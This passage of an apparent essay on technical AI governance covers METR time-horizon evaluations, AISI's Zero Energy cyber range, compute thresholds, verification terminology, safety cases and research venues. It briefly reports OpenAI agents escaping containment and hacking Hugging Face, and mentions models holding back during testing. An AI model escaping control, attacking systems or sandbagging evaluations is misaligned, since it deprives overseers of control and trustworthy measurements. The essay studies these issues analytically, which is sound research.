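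Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested a different assumption with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

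This supports a more general complaint by Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, that AI capability has no interval scale. On an interval scale, each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. Without such a scale, a steady doubling of time horizons does not show that capability is growing at a steady rate. The objection is serious for forecasters but matters less to a regulator who only needs to know whether a model is above or below a threshold, provided the threshold is in the right place.

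### METR's November 2026 report

METR's next update added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon of a public model had been about an hour in March 2025 and was now up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a program can check. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

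Models did worse where success depended on judgement. In one exercise, they designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this exercise, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. The bar must have been lower than what METR would need to use a design in its own work. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

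The report's full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is the cost of human comparisons. If two people attempted each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of specialist work, before counting failed attempts. The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, Faisal notes, so the scale is least certain at the task lengths METR now most needs to measure. METR will also need longer tasks soon. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, within a year.

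Judgement is also hard to measure because people have to decide whether a research plan is any good, and they may disagree, whereas a program can check whether code runs. The new suite has few tasks that people have to grade, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told *MIT Technology Review* that he welcomed the more creative tests but wanted much more work of this kind.

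There is already evidence that checkable tasks make models look more capable than they are. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its own capabilities index. OpenAI also reported that its models did worse on tasks its staff had given them than on METR's original tasks.

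In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to calculate that time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer than those on the companies' real work, at an 80 per cent success rate. The multiples are uncertain because they compare different tasks and convert scores from another index into time horizons. The direction is believable, though, because METR itself found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

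METR is also trying a method that needs no estimate of how long a task takes an unaided person. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to one of two AI models and gave each person eight hours to make the same program run faster. Random assignment, long used in medical research, ensures that the groups differ only by chance. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The pilot had a single task, so it is weak evidence about research in general. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a separate study in which evaluators with access inside Anthropic estimated how much AI speeds up the company's research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence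 the evaluators found most informative.

### A government runs the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government's science department, also evaluates AI models. It tests their hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range that represented a small, weakly defended company.

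AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber threats, reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, a model could succeed by finding a weakness the designers had planted. Zero Energy had no planted weakness, which improved construct validity because real companies do not deliberately put weaknesses in their networks for intruders to find.

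AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. The table adds the counts, median times and costs from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
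| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test conditions limit what the results show. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect the models' performance in public use, where cyber safeguards are on, because AISI switched those safeguards off for the tests. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The results are therefore good evidence of what the models can do on a hardened but unattended network, and weaker evidence of what they could do against a company whose security staff are watching.

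GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. If its true success rate were 78 per cent, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing so, so a rate much below 78 per cent is unlikely. But all 12 runs were on one network, like 12 questions about a single passage. They show that the model succeeds reliably on that network, but not how many others it could compromise.

AISI said the results supported OpenAI's own view that both models had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at its launch in mid-November. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November but published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the public got the model. The range had taken five months to build, and it reached the top of its scale the first time anyone used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected it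 to last much longer.

### What the calls for a science of evaluations produced

In January 2024 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, argued in *We Need a Science of Evals* that companies and governments were starting to base important decisions on tests that nobody had shown to be reliable. Melanie Sclar and colleagues had found that changing only a prompt's format, such as its spacing and punctuation, could move one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Apollo wanted clear statements of what each test measures, evidence that results hold up under small changes to the test, and, eventually, agreed standards like those in mature engineering fields.

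Laura Weidinger and colleagues took up the call in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025), drawing on the history of safety testing in fields such as transport and medicine. They asked for measures that predict how a system performs in use and are revised regularly as people learn from failures, and for institutions to maintain evaluation norms. This went beyond Apollo's concern with reliable results, since a test could give the same result every time and still fail to predict harm.

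The most successful product so far is shared software. In May 2024, AISI released Inspect, a free framework for building and running evaluations. An Inspect evaluation has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model attempts them and a "scorer" that marks the results. Another team can run the same evaluation on a different model, or change only the solver to test whether better tools raise the score. METR switched from its own system to Inspect for the enlarged suite of January 2026. AISI, a government institute, and METR, an independent non-profit, now use the same tool, so people and tests can move between them more easily. Sharing a tool does not make a test valid, because two teams can perfectly reproduce each other's results on a badly chosen task.

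Reporting standards have made less progress. *STREAM* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should disclose about tests for chemical and biological dangers, including how the test relates to a threat, how testers tried to elicit the model's full ability, how people performed on the same test and how the results affected the company's conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. These disclosures help readers judge whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it was given poor tools. But STREAM is voluntary and covers only one area of risk, and companies may be unable to disclose much about a confidential test without compromising it.

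The demand for validity is the furthest from being met. Bean and colleagues' figure of 16 per cent was published almost a year after Miller explained the statistics in terms any machine learning researcher could follow, although most of the benchmarks they reviewed were older than Miller's advice. Better reporting would fix the missing error margins fairly easily, but finding out whether a test predicts real harm requires data from actual use, and developers hold most of it.

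### A separate field, or machine learning with better statistics

Evaluation is probably becoming a measurement field of its own. It has public data that outsiders reanalyse, disputes about its units, and shared instruments. METR's researchers could score evaluations designed by AI only because they had a working sense of what makes an evaluation good. In 2026, a workshop on AI measurement organised through the Stanford AIMS Lab was open to submissions from researchers in machine learning, statistics, psychometrics, economics and policy.

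Such a field would have little in common with the rest of technical AI governance. An engineer designing a tamper-proof enclosure has no use for item-response theory, and a researcher timing software engineers at their work need not know how a chip rounds numbers. Some projects would need both kinds of work. A treaty that banned models above a certain level of hacking ability, for example, would need an evaluation to set the level and a chip or data-centre mechanism to confirm that the model tested was the one in use. But cooperation on a treaty would require only an exchange between the two groups. Evidence that evaluation is a creole would therefore not show that technical AI governance as a whole is one.

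Nearly everything in this section can also be explained without a new field. Machine learning researchers have long built benchmarks, and companies use many of the same tests to improve and advertise their products. Error margins, random assignment and item-response theory are standard methods. Educational testers were fitting logistic curves to right and wrong answers well before METR did. Fithian was able to assess time horizons with ordinary statistical tools, as one would expect if the method still belonged to statistics.

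METR's time horizon partly passes the test of methods. Educational testers normally infer difficulty from how test takers perform, researchers who time people at work usually want to learn about people, and machine learning researchers mostly counted correct answers. METR used the time people take to complete tasks to measure AI systems, which was new to all three groups. The method has been in regular use since 2025, unlike the verification researchers' combined system. The success is only partial because the method measures AI progress in general and would be just as useful if there were no rules to enforce.

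The practices that governance added are a better candidate for a native method: drawing out a model's full ability, checking whether it is holding back, and deciding how much reassurance to take from its failures. Psychologists have tests for people who feign poor memory, but AI evaluators also have to deal with a developer that chooses which version of the model to submit. The last practice is the least developed. If a model fails Zero Energy 12 times out of 12, its true success rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, by the same calculation as before. At that rate, an attacker with ten tries would have a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and ten tries at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total less than $1,700.

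A statistician can calculate those figures, but the number of failures a regulator should demand depends on how many attempts an attacker can make, how much harm one success would do, how likely it is that the model was holding back, and how long a developer can reasonably be made to wait. Neither STREAM nor the EU's code of practice sets a number.

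## The vocabulary shared by engineers and policymakers

Lawmakers have been more willing to set numerical thresholds for computing power than for test results. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in FLOP, above which a model or its developer faces extra rules. Engineers, lawyers and diplomats all use the term, so it is a good test of whether their shared vocabulary amounts to a shared language.

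### Estimating the size of a training run

The usual estimate is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the forward pass, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about four more. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model from 2024:

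6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This run is above a threshold of 10²⁵ and below one of 10²⁶.

The formula is easy to misuse because many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *N* should include only those. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 40 billion at a time, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Using the full trillion gives 9 × 10²⁵, which is 25 times too high. The formula also leaves out the computation used to generate answers during reinforcement learning and the extra arithmetic for very long inputs. These errors matter little to an engineer who only wants to know whether a new run is three times or thirty times the size of the last one.

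### What the laws do with the number

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, makes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations part of its definition of a frontier model, so evidence about a model's abilities doesn't affect whether it qualifies. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also uses 10²⁶. Illinois has since enacted a frontier law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress has not passed an equivalent, though *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and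 Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills in early December.

Legislators often pair a compute threshold with a dollar amount. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, they narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns by excluding models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue at which a company counts as a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million. The earlier *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have applied a $10 million cost test to some modified models and raised that amount with inflation.

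Treaty proposals use the same unit for stronger measures. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. Those four are by Al Ramiah, Scher, Miotti and Aguirre, some of them with colleagues. The paper separates "strict" thresholds, above which a run is forbidden, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. The table applies the thresholds from these four proposals and the laws to the model in the example.

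| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Result for a run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk |
| California and New York laws | 10²⁶ | Outside the law |
| Scher's proposal | Regulated 10²², strict 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Al Ramiah's proposal | Strict 10²⁵ | Ban |
| Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals | Regulated 10²⁵, strict 10²⁷ | Licence or monitoring |

Engineers and policymakers would agree on the size of a training run, but they disagree about what should follow from it, much as Galison's traders could exchange an object without agreeing on its use.

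An engineer treats the number of training operations as a rough measure of scale, while a lawmaker wants a threshold that officials can apply. Training a 400-billion-parameter model on 41 trillion tokens takes 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations and falls outside California's law, but training it on 42 trillion takes 1.01 × 10²⁶ and is covered. No engineer would expect to notice a difference between the two models. A lawmaker can accept a somewhat arbitrary cutoff, as with a voting age, because everyone can know in advance where it is.

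Outsiders get a simpler version of this vocabulary. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, 2026) describes the laws to British politicians as covering language models "trained with lots of 'compute'", like ChatGPT. This is foreigner talk, the simplified speech people use with non-native speakers, and it omits the figure for compute, its unit and the rules for counting it. It gives a politician a rough idea of which companies a law affects, but not enough detail to draft an amendment.

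Even within one statute, "threshold" can refer to different things. The compute threshold in California's SB 53 concerns the model, while its reporting threshold concerns the kind of incident. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concluded that the same incident was reportable in Europe.

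### Whether compute tracks risk

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing. One reason is that a model can make up for less training by using more computation when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. None of the laws it surveys imposes duties based on the computation used for inference.

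Better algorithms cause a similar problem. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. An ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ four years later, far below California's threshold. The largest runs would meanwhile keep growing, so a fixed threshold could miss dangerous models while covering more and more ordinary ones. The California Legislature acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised the concern about covering ordinary models on 30 November 2026, arguing that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ could burden smaller developers. That threshold is about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns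 Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Robi Rahman found in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) that spreading training across many small sites also weakens compute thresholds, because it makes large runs harder to detect.

The best defense of compute thresholds is that a regulator can know a model's training compute before training starts, because the developer must first choose the size of the model and the amount of data, then buy or rent enough chips. Evaluations can be run only once a model exists. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, therefore defends a threshold as a way to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, such as reporting and evaluations. *Beyond Training* criticizes thresholds but also keeps them as a "useful pre-screen".

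This is a good defence of a threshold that selects models for examination. It fits the EU's law better than California's, because the Commission can still regulate a dangerous model that used little compute. Under SB 53, a model below the compute threshold is not a frontier model, however capable it is.

### Rules for outsiders

The physics textbooks by Bjorken and Drell help show what a good simplification can do. In the 1964 volume, written for experimenters, they set out to turn the use of particle diagrams into "a bag of tricks", and they left the proofs for the 1965 volume, written for theorists. Galison calls the language of the first volume "out-talk" and that of the second "in-talk". Out-talk could still be difficult, since some calculations in the first volume were more elaborate than the proofs in the second. Bjorken and Drell suggested that the rules for using the diagrams might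 outlive the theory behind them.

The formula 6*ND* is out-talk of this kind. An official can multiply the three numbers without understanding the backward pass, and an engineer will accept the result as a reasonable estimate of training compute. If compute stops being a good guide to capability, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations will remain in California's law until someone amends it.

Reuel and colleagues wrote a different kind of out-talk in the two-page policy brief attached to their catalogue of problems. The main text describes technical work as identifying areas that need "governance intervention", which the brief changes to "policy intervention". This makes the work sound mainly meant for governments, although their definition of governance also covers decisions by companies and others. The main text also defines verification and explains why it matters. The brief omits the definition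 and keeps only the explanation that verification establishes trust and confirms compliance.

In the brief, Reuel and colleagues left out their neutral stance on policy proposals and their warnings about surveillance and conflicting aims. They added recommendations that governments and other funders pay for the research, that policymakers work closely with technical experts, that government AI safety institutes do more than run evaluations, and that future summits and international bodies give the field more attention. In the main text they cautioned about the "pitfalls of techno-solutionism", but in the brief they predicted that such an approach "is unlikely to succeed". They kept some doubts, and still called the use of hardware mechanisms for governance "largely unproven".

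Readers of the brief learn what to fund and whom to consult, but they could not use it to decide whether a particular mechanism works, whereas readers of Bjorken and Drell's first volume could calculate something and check it against an experiment. The brief is therefore closer to foreigner talk than to a working pidgin. The compute threshold is the better example of a shared tool.

### Three meanings of "verification"

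In engineering, verification means checking a product against its specification. ISO 9000, the international standard for quality-management terms, defines it as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Engineers distinguish this from validation, which means checking whether the product suits its intended use. For example, a bridge built exactly to a bad design would pass verification but fail validation.

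Arms-control specialists use "verification" to mean judging whether a state is keeping its obligations. The state may be hiding something, so inspectors have to look for undeclared activity as well as check what it has declared. MIRI writes of verifying compliance "in an environment of low trust".

President Reagan made the phrase "trust but verify" famous in nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union. California's approach to AI starts with much more trust than those negotiations did. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, while government bodies check their claims.

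Two newer Californian laws use the word "verification" differently again. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes SB 813 as creating a framework for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems for safety and risk, and AB 1405 as setting up a register of auditors, who assess whether systems comply with state law. An arms-control specialist would call the auditors' work verification, since it concerns compliance. An engineer might call much of the verification organisations' work validation, since a system can meet its specification and still be unsafe.

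Suppose a verification organisation tests a model and finds its risks acceptable. A Californian official could reasonably describe the model as verified. An engineer would want to know which requirements it had met. A treaty inspector would ask whether the company was using the model it had submitted, and whether it was training another elsewhere. If the company used that verification to show a foreign government that it was obeying a treaty, the two sides could sign an agreement while expecting different evidence.

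The main-text definition of verification by Reuel and colleagues covers the ability of "developers or third parties" to verify claims about AI systems, so it includes a company checking its own claims. Engineers do this routinely, but a treaty inspector would not accept it as sufficient. The definition therefore does not settle what counts as verification.

### Safety cases

The term "safety case" has kept more of its original meaning as it has spread. A British defence standard, Def Stan 00-56, defines it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The context is essential because an aircraft that is safe for training flights may not be safe for mid-air refuelling.

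The law also determines who must accept the argument. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore installations to submit safety cases to a regulator. An operator could not run an installation until the regulator had accepted its case, so the burden was on the operator to show that the installation was safe.

Arms control has no close equivalent to the safety case. An inspector checks whether a state has kept within agreed limits, but complying with a treaty does not make a missile safer. A government that adopted safety cases for AI treaties would have to decide whether rivals should show that their models were safe or only that they had obeyed the treaty.

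In AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues defined a safety case in 2024 as a "structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe". This is narrower than the engineering definition, since a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe could still seriously harm individual users. Marie Buhl and colleagues kept closer to the engineering definition in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, published the same year, and asked for an argument that a system is "safe enough in a given operational context". The EU's code of practice requires a document with a similar purpose but calls it a Model Report.

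Clymer and colleagues also sorted the arguments a developer could make for a model's safety. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy enough not to cause one. A later argument might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. These categories help specialists work out what an evaluation implies. Once a model has broken into a hardened test network, for example, its developer can no longer cite inability as the reason it is safe from misuse by hackers, and has to show that the safeguards work.

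A field that borrows a term such as "safety case" can also repeat the failures of earlier practice. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. AI developers who write safety cases for models they already want to release would be tempted to make the same assumption.

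### Questions that specialists ask in these terms

A pidgin would be enough to tell a company that its model is above a threshold. Deciding what should count towards the threshold takes more. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations and puts it just below the EU's line. A larger model with 400 billion parameters wrote three trillion of those tokens. Writing them required only forward passes, at two operations per parameter and token:

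2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If this work counts, the total is 1.14 × 10²⁵ and the model exceeds the threshold. The AI Act's explanatory recitals include synthetic data generation in training compute. California's definition includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data.

An engineer can do this calculation and a lawyer can read the statutes, so they can apply either rule just by exchanging information. Designing a better rule is harder. If it ignores synthetic data, a developer can move much of the work into a model that writes training material for another. If it counts everything, a small company might have to find out how much compute a supplier used to write the text it bought. The designer has to judge the effect on the model's abilities, what evidence a company could produce and how it might evade the rule.

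Specialists have begun to distinguish between types of computing limit. Scher's treaty proposal, described in *How to Catch a GPU*, sets a separate strict limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training a model receives after its main run. Other proposals also limit processing speed in FLOP per second, which measures the capacity of a cluster of chips rather than the computation used in a particular run. A legislator who confused the two units could regulate a data centre by mistake when trying to regulate a model.

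Specialists also argue about whether the term is any good, which Galison would count as reflection on the language itself. Hooker's criticism is one example. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a first filter while advising against using it alone to choose safeguards. Hooker and Heim were two of the 2024 problem list's 33 authors, so the dispute was within the field as well as between engineers and policymakers.

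"Compute threshold" comes closest to being shared vocabulary, because a few specialists use it to pose new questions and argue about the answers, though most legislators need only the pidgin version. "Safety case" is a useful term borrowed from safety engineering, and AI researchers are starting to extend it. "Verification" is still a pidgin word, and a risky one, because people can agree that they want verification without noticing that they want different things.

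## Where the work is presented, reviewed and published

People who argue about what a compute threshold should count need venues for the argument. The test of venues is whether a field has its own journals, meetings and networks for exchanging preprints (papers circulated before formal review). Galison pointed out that experimental physicists had all three.

Technical AI governance has many meetings but seems to have no journal of its own. Its researchers post preprints on arXiv, which also serves the rest of computer science and much of physics.

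### The workshops at ICML

The closest the field has to its own meeting is a one-day workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The first was Bucknall, Soder and colleagues' *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025), held in Vancouver on 19 July 2025. Its eight organisers also included Reuel, who had led the 2024 problem list with Bucknall, and Robert Trager, who worked with Harack on verifying AI agreements. Soder announced in *Technical Infrastructure for AI oversight* that staff from AISI, the EU AI Office and their American and Canadian counterparts would take part. The affiliations on the problem list had included no government bodies.

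The Vancouver programme lists 27 papers, five of them scheduled as talks, including O'Gara's on chip mechanisms. Dan Boneh, a Stanford cryptographer, co-wrote one of the others, and another had 34 authors, including the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. According to the page for the evening social, *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025* (2025), 225 people attended. The organisers had invited anyone interested, so this is evidence of curiosity about the field rather than of its size.

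Soder organised the second workshop, in Seoul on 10 July 2026, with Kevin Wei, a co-author of one of the Vancouver papers. They defined the subject in almost the same words as Reuel and colleagues. MIRI had six papers there. One was Cankaya's study of exact re-runs, which won the best paper award. Another was Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window*, which argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait too long. Barnett, Rahman and Scher had also had papers in Vancouver.

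ICML's programmes give no submission or acceptance figures for either year, and the Seoul listing names no speakers, so it is hard to tell how selective the workshops were. But if the Seoul workshop accepted about as many papers as the Vancouver one, one team at a non-profit wrote more than a fifth of Seoul's papers, which suggests a small pool of authors.

### A place in someone else's conference

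Machine learning researchers decided whether the Seoul workshop would happen. ICML received 247 workshop proposals for 2026, up from about 150 the year before, and accepted 44 of them, or 18 per cent. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026), the two workshop chairs explain that they made the selection themselves, without outside reviewers. They first removed proposals with any shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers or a topic irrelevant to the ICML audience, which left about 70. They then compared proposals on similar topics and settled the final list partly by their "personal taste as scientists".

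Governance may have had an advantage because it was an unusual topic. At least 60 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and the chairs accepted only a handful of these to leave room for other subjects.

A workshop accepted one year is not guaranteed a place the next. Neu and Paquette decided case by case whether to let the same group repeat a workshop or give the topic to a new one. If a governance proposal always reached the shortlist and then had the same chance as the average shortlisted proposal in 2026, which was 44 in 70, or about 63 per cent, the probability of it running three years in a row would be 0.63³, or about one in four. ICML's call for workshops also lists novelty among its criteria, explained as an "emerging topic", alongside fit with the conference's papers and past workshops. A governance workshop would be harder to present as new each year as the field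 became established, though a workshop on machine learning for code still reached its fifth edition in Seoul.

In their proposal for the *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei wrote that the field "lacks a consistent, dedicated venue for sharing research". They had a reason to stress the gap because they were asking for a workshop slot, but they were also among the people best placed to know whether such a venue existed. The way ICML chooses workshops makes it hard for their workshop to become that venue.

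### Other meetings and their hosts

Several other meetings cover parts of the same work. Most take place at, or next to, a conference that belongs to an older field.

| Meeting | Time and place | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatable ML | December 2025, with NeurIPS | Machine learning |
| Private AI governance | December 2025, Copenhagen, with EurIPS | Machine learning |
| AIGOV | January 2026, Singapore, with AAAI | Artificial intelligence research |
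| Technical Innovations for AI Policy | March 2026, Washington | Think tanks and a safety non-profit |
| Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD) | May 2026, San Francisco, beside IEEE Security and Privacy | Computer security |
| AI Measurement Science | October 2026, San Francisco, with COLM | Machine learning, especially language models |
| Technologies for AI Governance | November 2026, Hong Kong | Computer and data science |
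| Treaty verification meeting | Two days in Berkeley | No parent discipline; a non-profit convened it |

The Berkeley meeting had the most distinctive agenda. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, brought together about 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and non-profits. Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that they discussed what to build and who should build it. They mostly agreed on a first version in which one side declares its workloads and the other checks them with devices added to the data centre. They disagreed about how much a working system would change political leaders' minds.

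None of the parent disciplines would have set that agenda, which counts in the field's favour. But Cankaya also wrote that the research community was in its "infant stages" and short of talent and money. He listed the people it needed, including cryptographers, engineers who build hardware for high-frequency trading, and arms control veterans. He described a treaty-oriented verification community in mainland China as "essentially nonexistent", which is a problem because China would have to accept the methods.

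The San Francisco workshop on verification was larger and closer to an established field. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, two non-profits concerned with AI risk, organised the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) alongside a leading computer security conference. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended, according to the organisers' report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The speakers included the cryptographer Ari Juels of Cornell Tech; Adam Chlipala of MIT, who works on mathematical proofs that software is correct; Miles Brundage, who had led the 2020 report on verifiable claims; and Gabriel Kulp, one of O'Gara's co-authors in Vancouver.

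AViD was closed to the public, and participants agreed not to reveal who said what. The organisers later put the talks on YouTube, so outsiders can follow the presentations but not the arguments in the breakout sessions. Keeping those sessions private suits a subject in which people discuss how to defeat each other's security, but it makes it harder for newcomers to learn which ideas the specialists rejected and why.

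The regulation workshops brought in lawyers and officials. The *Call for Papers* (2025) for Regulatable ML (RegML) invited work on audits modelled on the EU's AI Act, on liability for harm by AI agents, and on cooperation between geopolitical rivals. In Copenhagen, EurIPS's *Beyond Regulation* (2025) had speakers from AISI, the EU AI Office and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. Soder spoke there, as did Carlos Mougan, who had helped organise the Vancouver workshop and was now at the EU AI Office. One morning's programme included both a talk on using liability law against catastrophic AI risk and a paper on whether AI companies overcharge users by miscounting tokens. Each speaker could have prepared with one kind of training, but listeners would have needed more than one to follow both.

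Measurement researchers met separately from verification researchers, at the Stanford AIMS Lab's workshop. It had one track for research papers and another for entrants to a competition, the Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge. A competition gives researchers a shared way to compare methods, which those working on verification do not yet have. The separate meetings are another sign that evaluation may be becoming its own field.

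FAR.AI held a conference in Washington with three policy research organisations, the Center for a New American Security, RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation. The event, described in *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), brought together more than 200 policymakers, researchers and technologists to turn technical research into policy. It gave the field an audience for its results but was not a venue for reviewing them.

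### The same name for different communities

The Hong Kong workshop has nearly the same name as the ICML one, and in 2025 both used the initials TAIG, but the people are different. Lingnan University in Hong Kong runs the series, and held the 2025 edition in Italy with the University of Bologna. *2025 International Workshop on Technologies for AI Governance (TAIG)* (Borghesi, 2025) lists computer and data scientists from the two universities as organisers. None of them appears among the organisers or authors at ICML in Vancouver, and neither do the speakers named in *Lingnan University and the University of Bologna co-host International Workshop* (Asia Research News, 2025) or the three organisers of the 2026 edition.

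The subjects overlap only partly. The topics in TAIG's *2026 International Workshop on Technologies for AI Governance* (2026) include regulation, human oversight, fairness and explaining a model's decisions, but not chips or treaty verification. In Bologna, Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research objected that regulators rely too much on the scale of computation, and proposed measuring how many decisions a system can make by itself. Hooker had made a similar objection to compute thresholds the year before. Two communities can reach the same question separately, so having a name and an objection in common is weak evidence that they form a single field.

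The phrase "technical AI governance" has also acquired a second meaning. The organisers of AIGOV, the workshop in Singapore, used it for "alignment methods, safety mechanisms, verification frameworks for autonomous systems". Reuel and colleagues would include alignment methods, which make a model behave as its developers intend, only where the work supports governance. Someone who searched for the field by name would find work that uses the phrase in both senses.

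### What non-archival means

Many of these workshops are non-archival, meaning the organisers review papers and may post them online but do not formally publish them. ICML's official proceedings also exclude workshop papers. Authors can get comments on unfinished work and then submit the same paper to a journal or conference. The Copenhagen organisers also welcomed papers that had already appeared elsewhere (*Call for Papers*, 2025).

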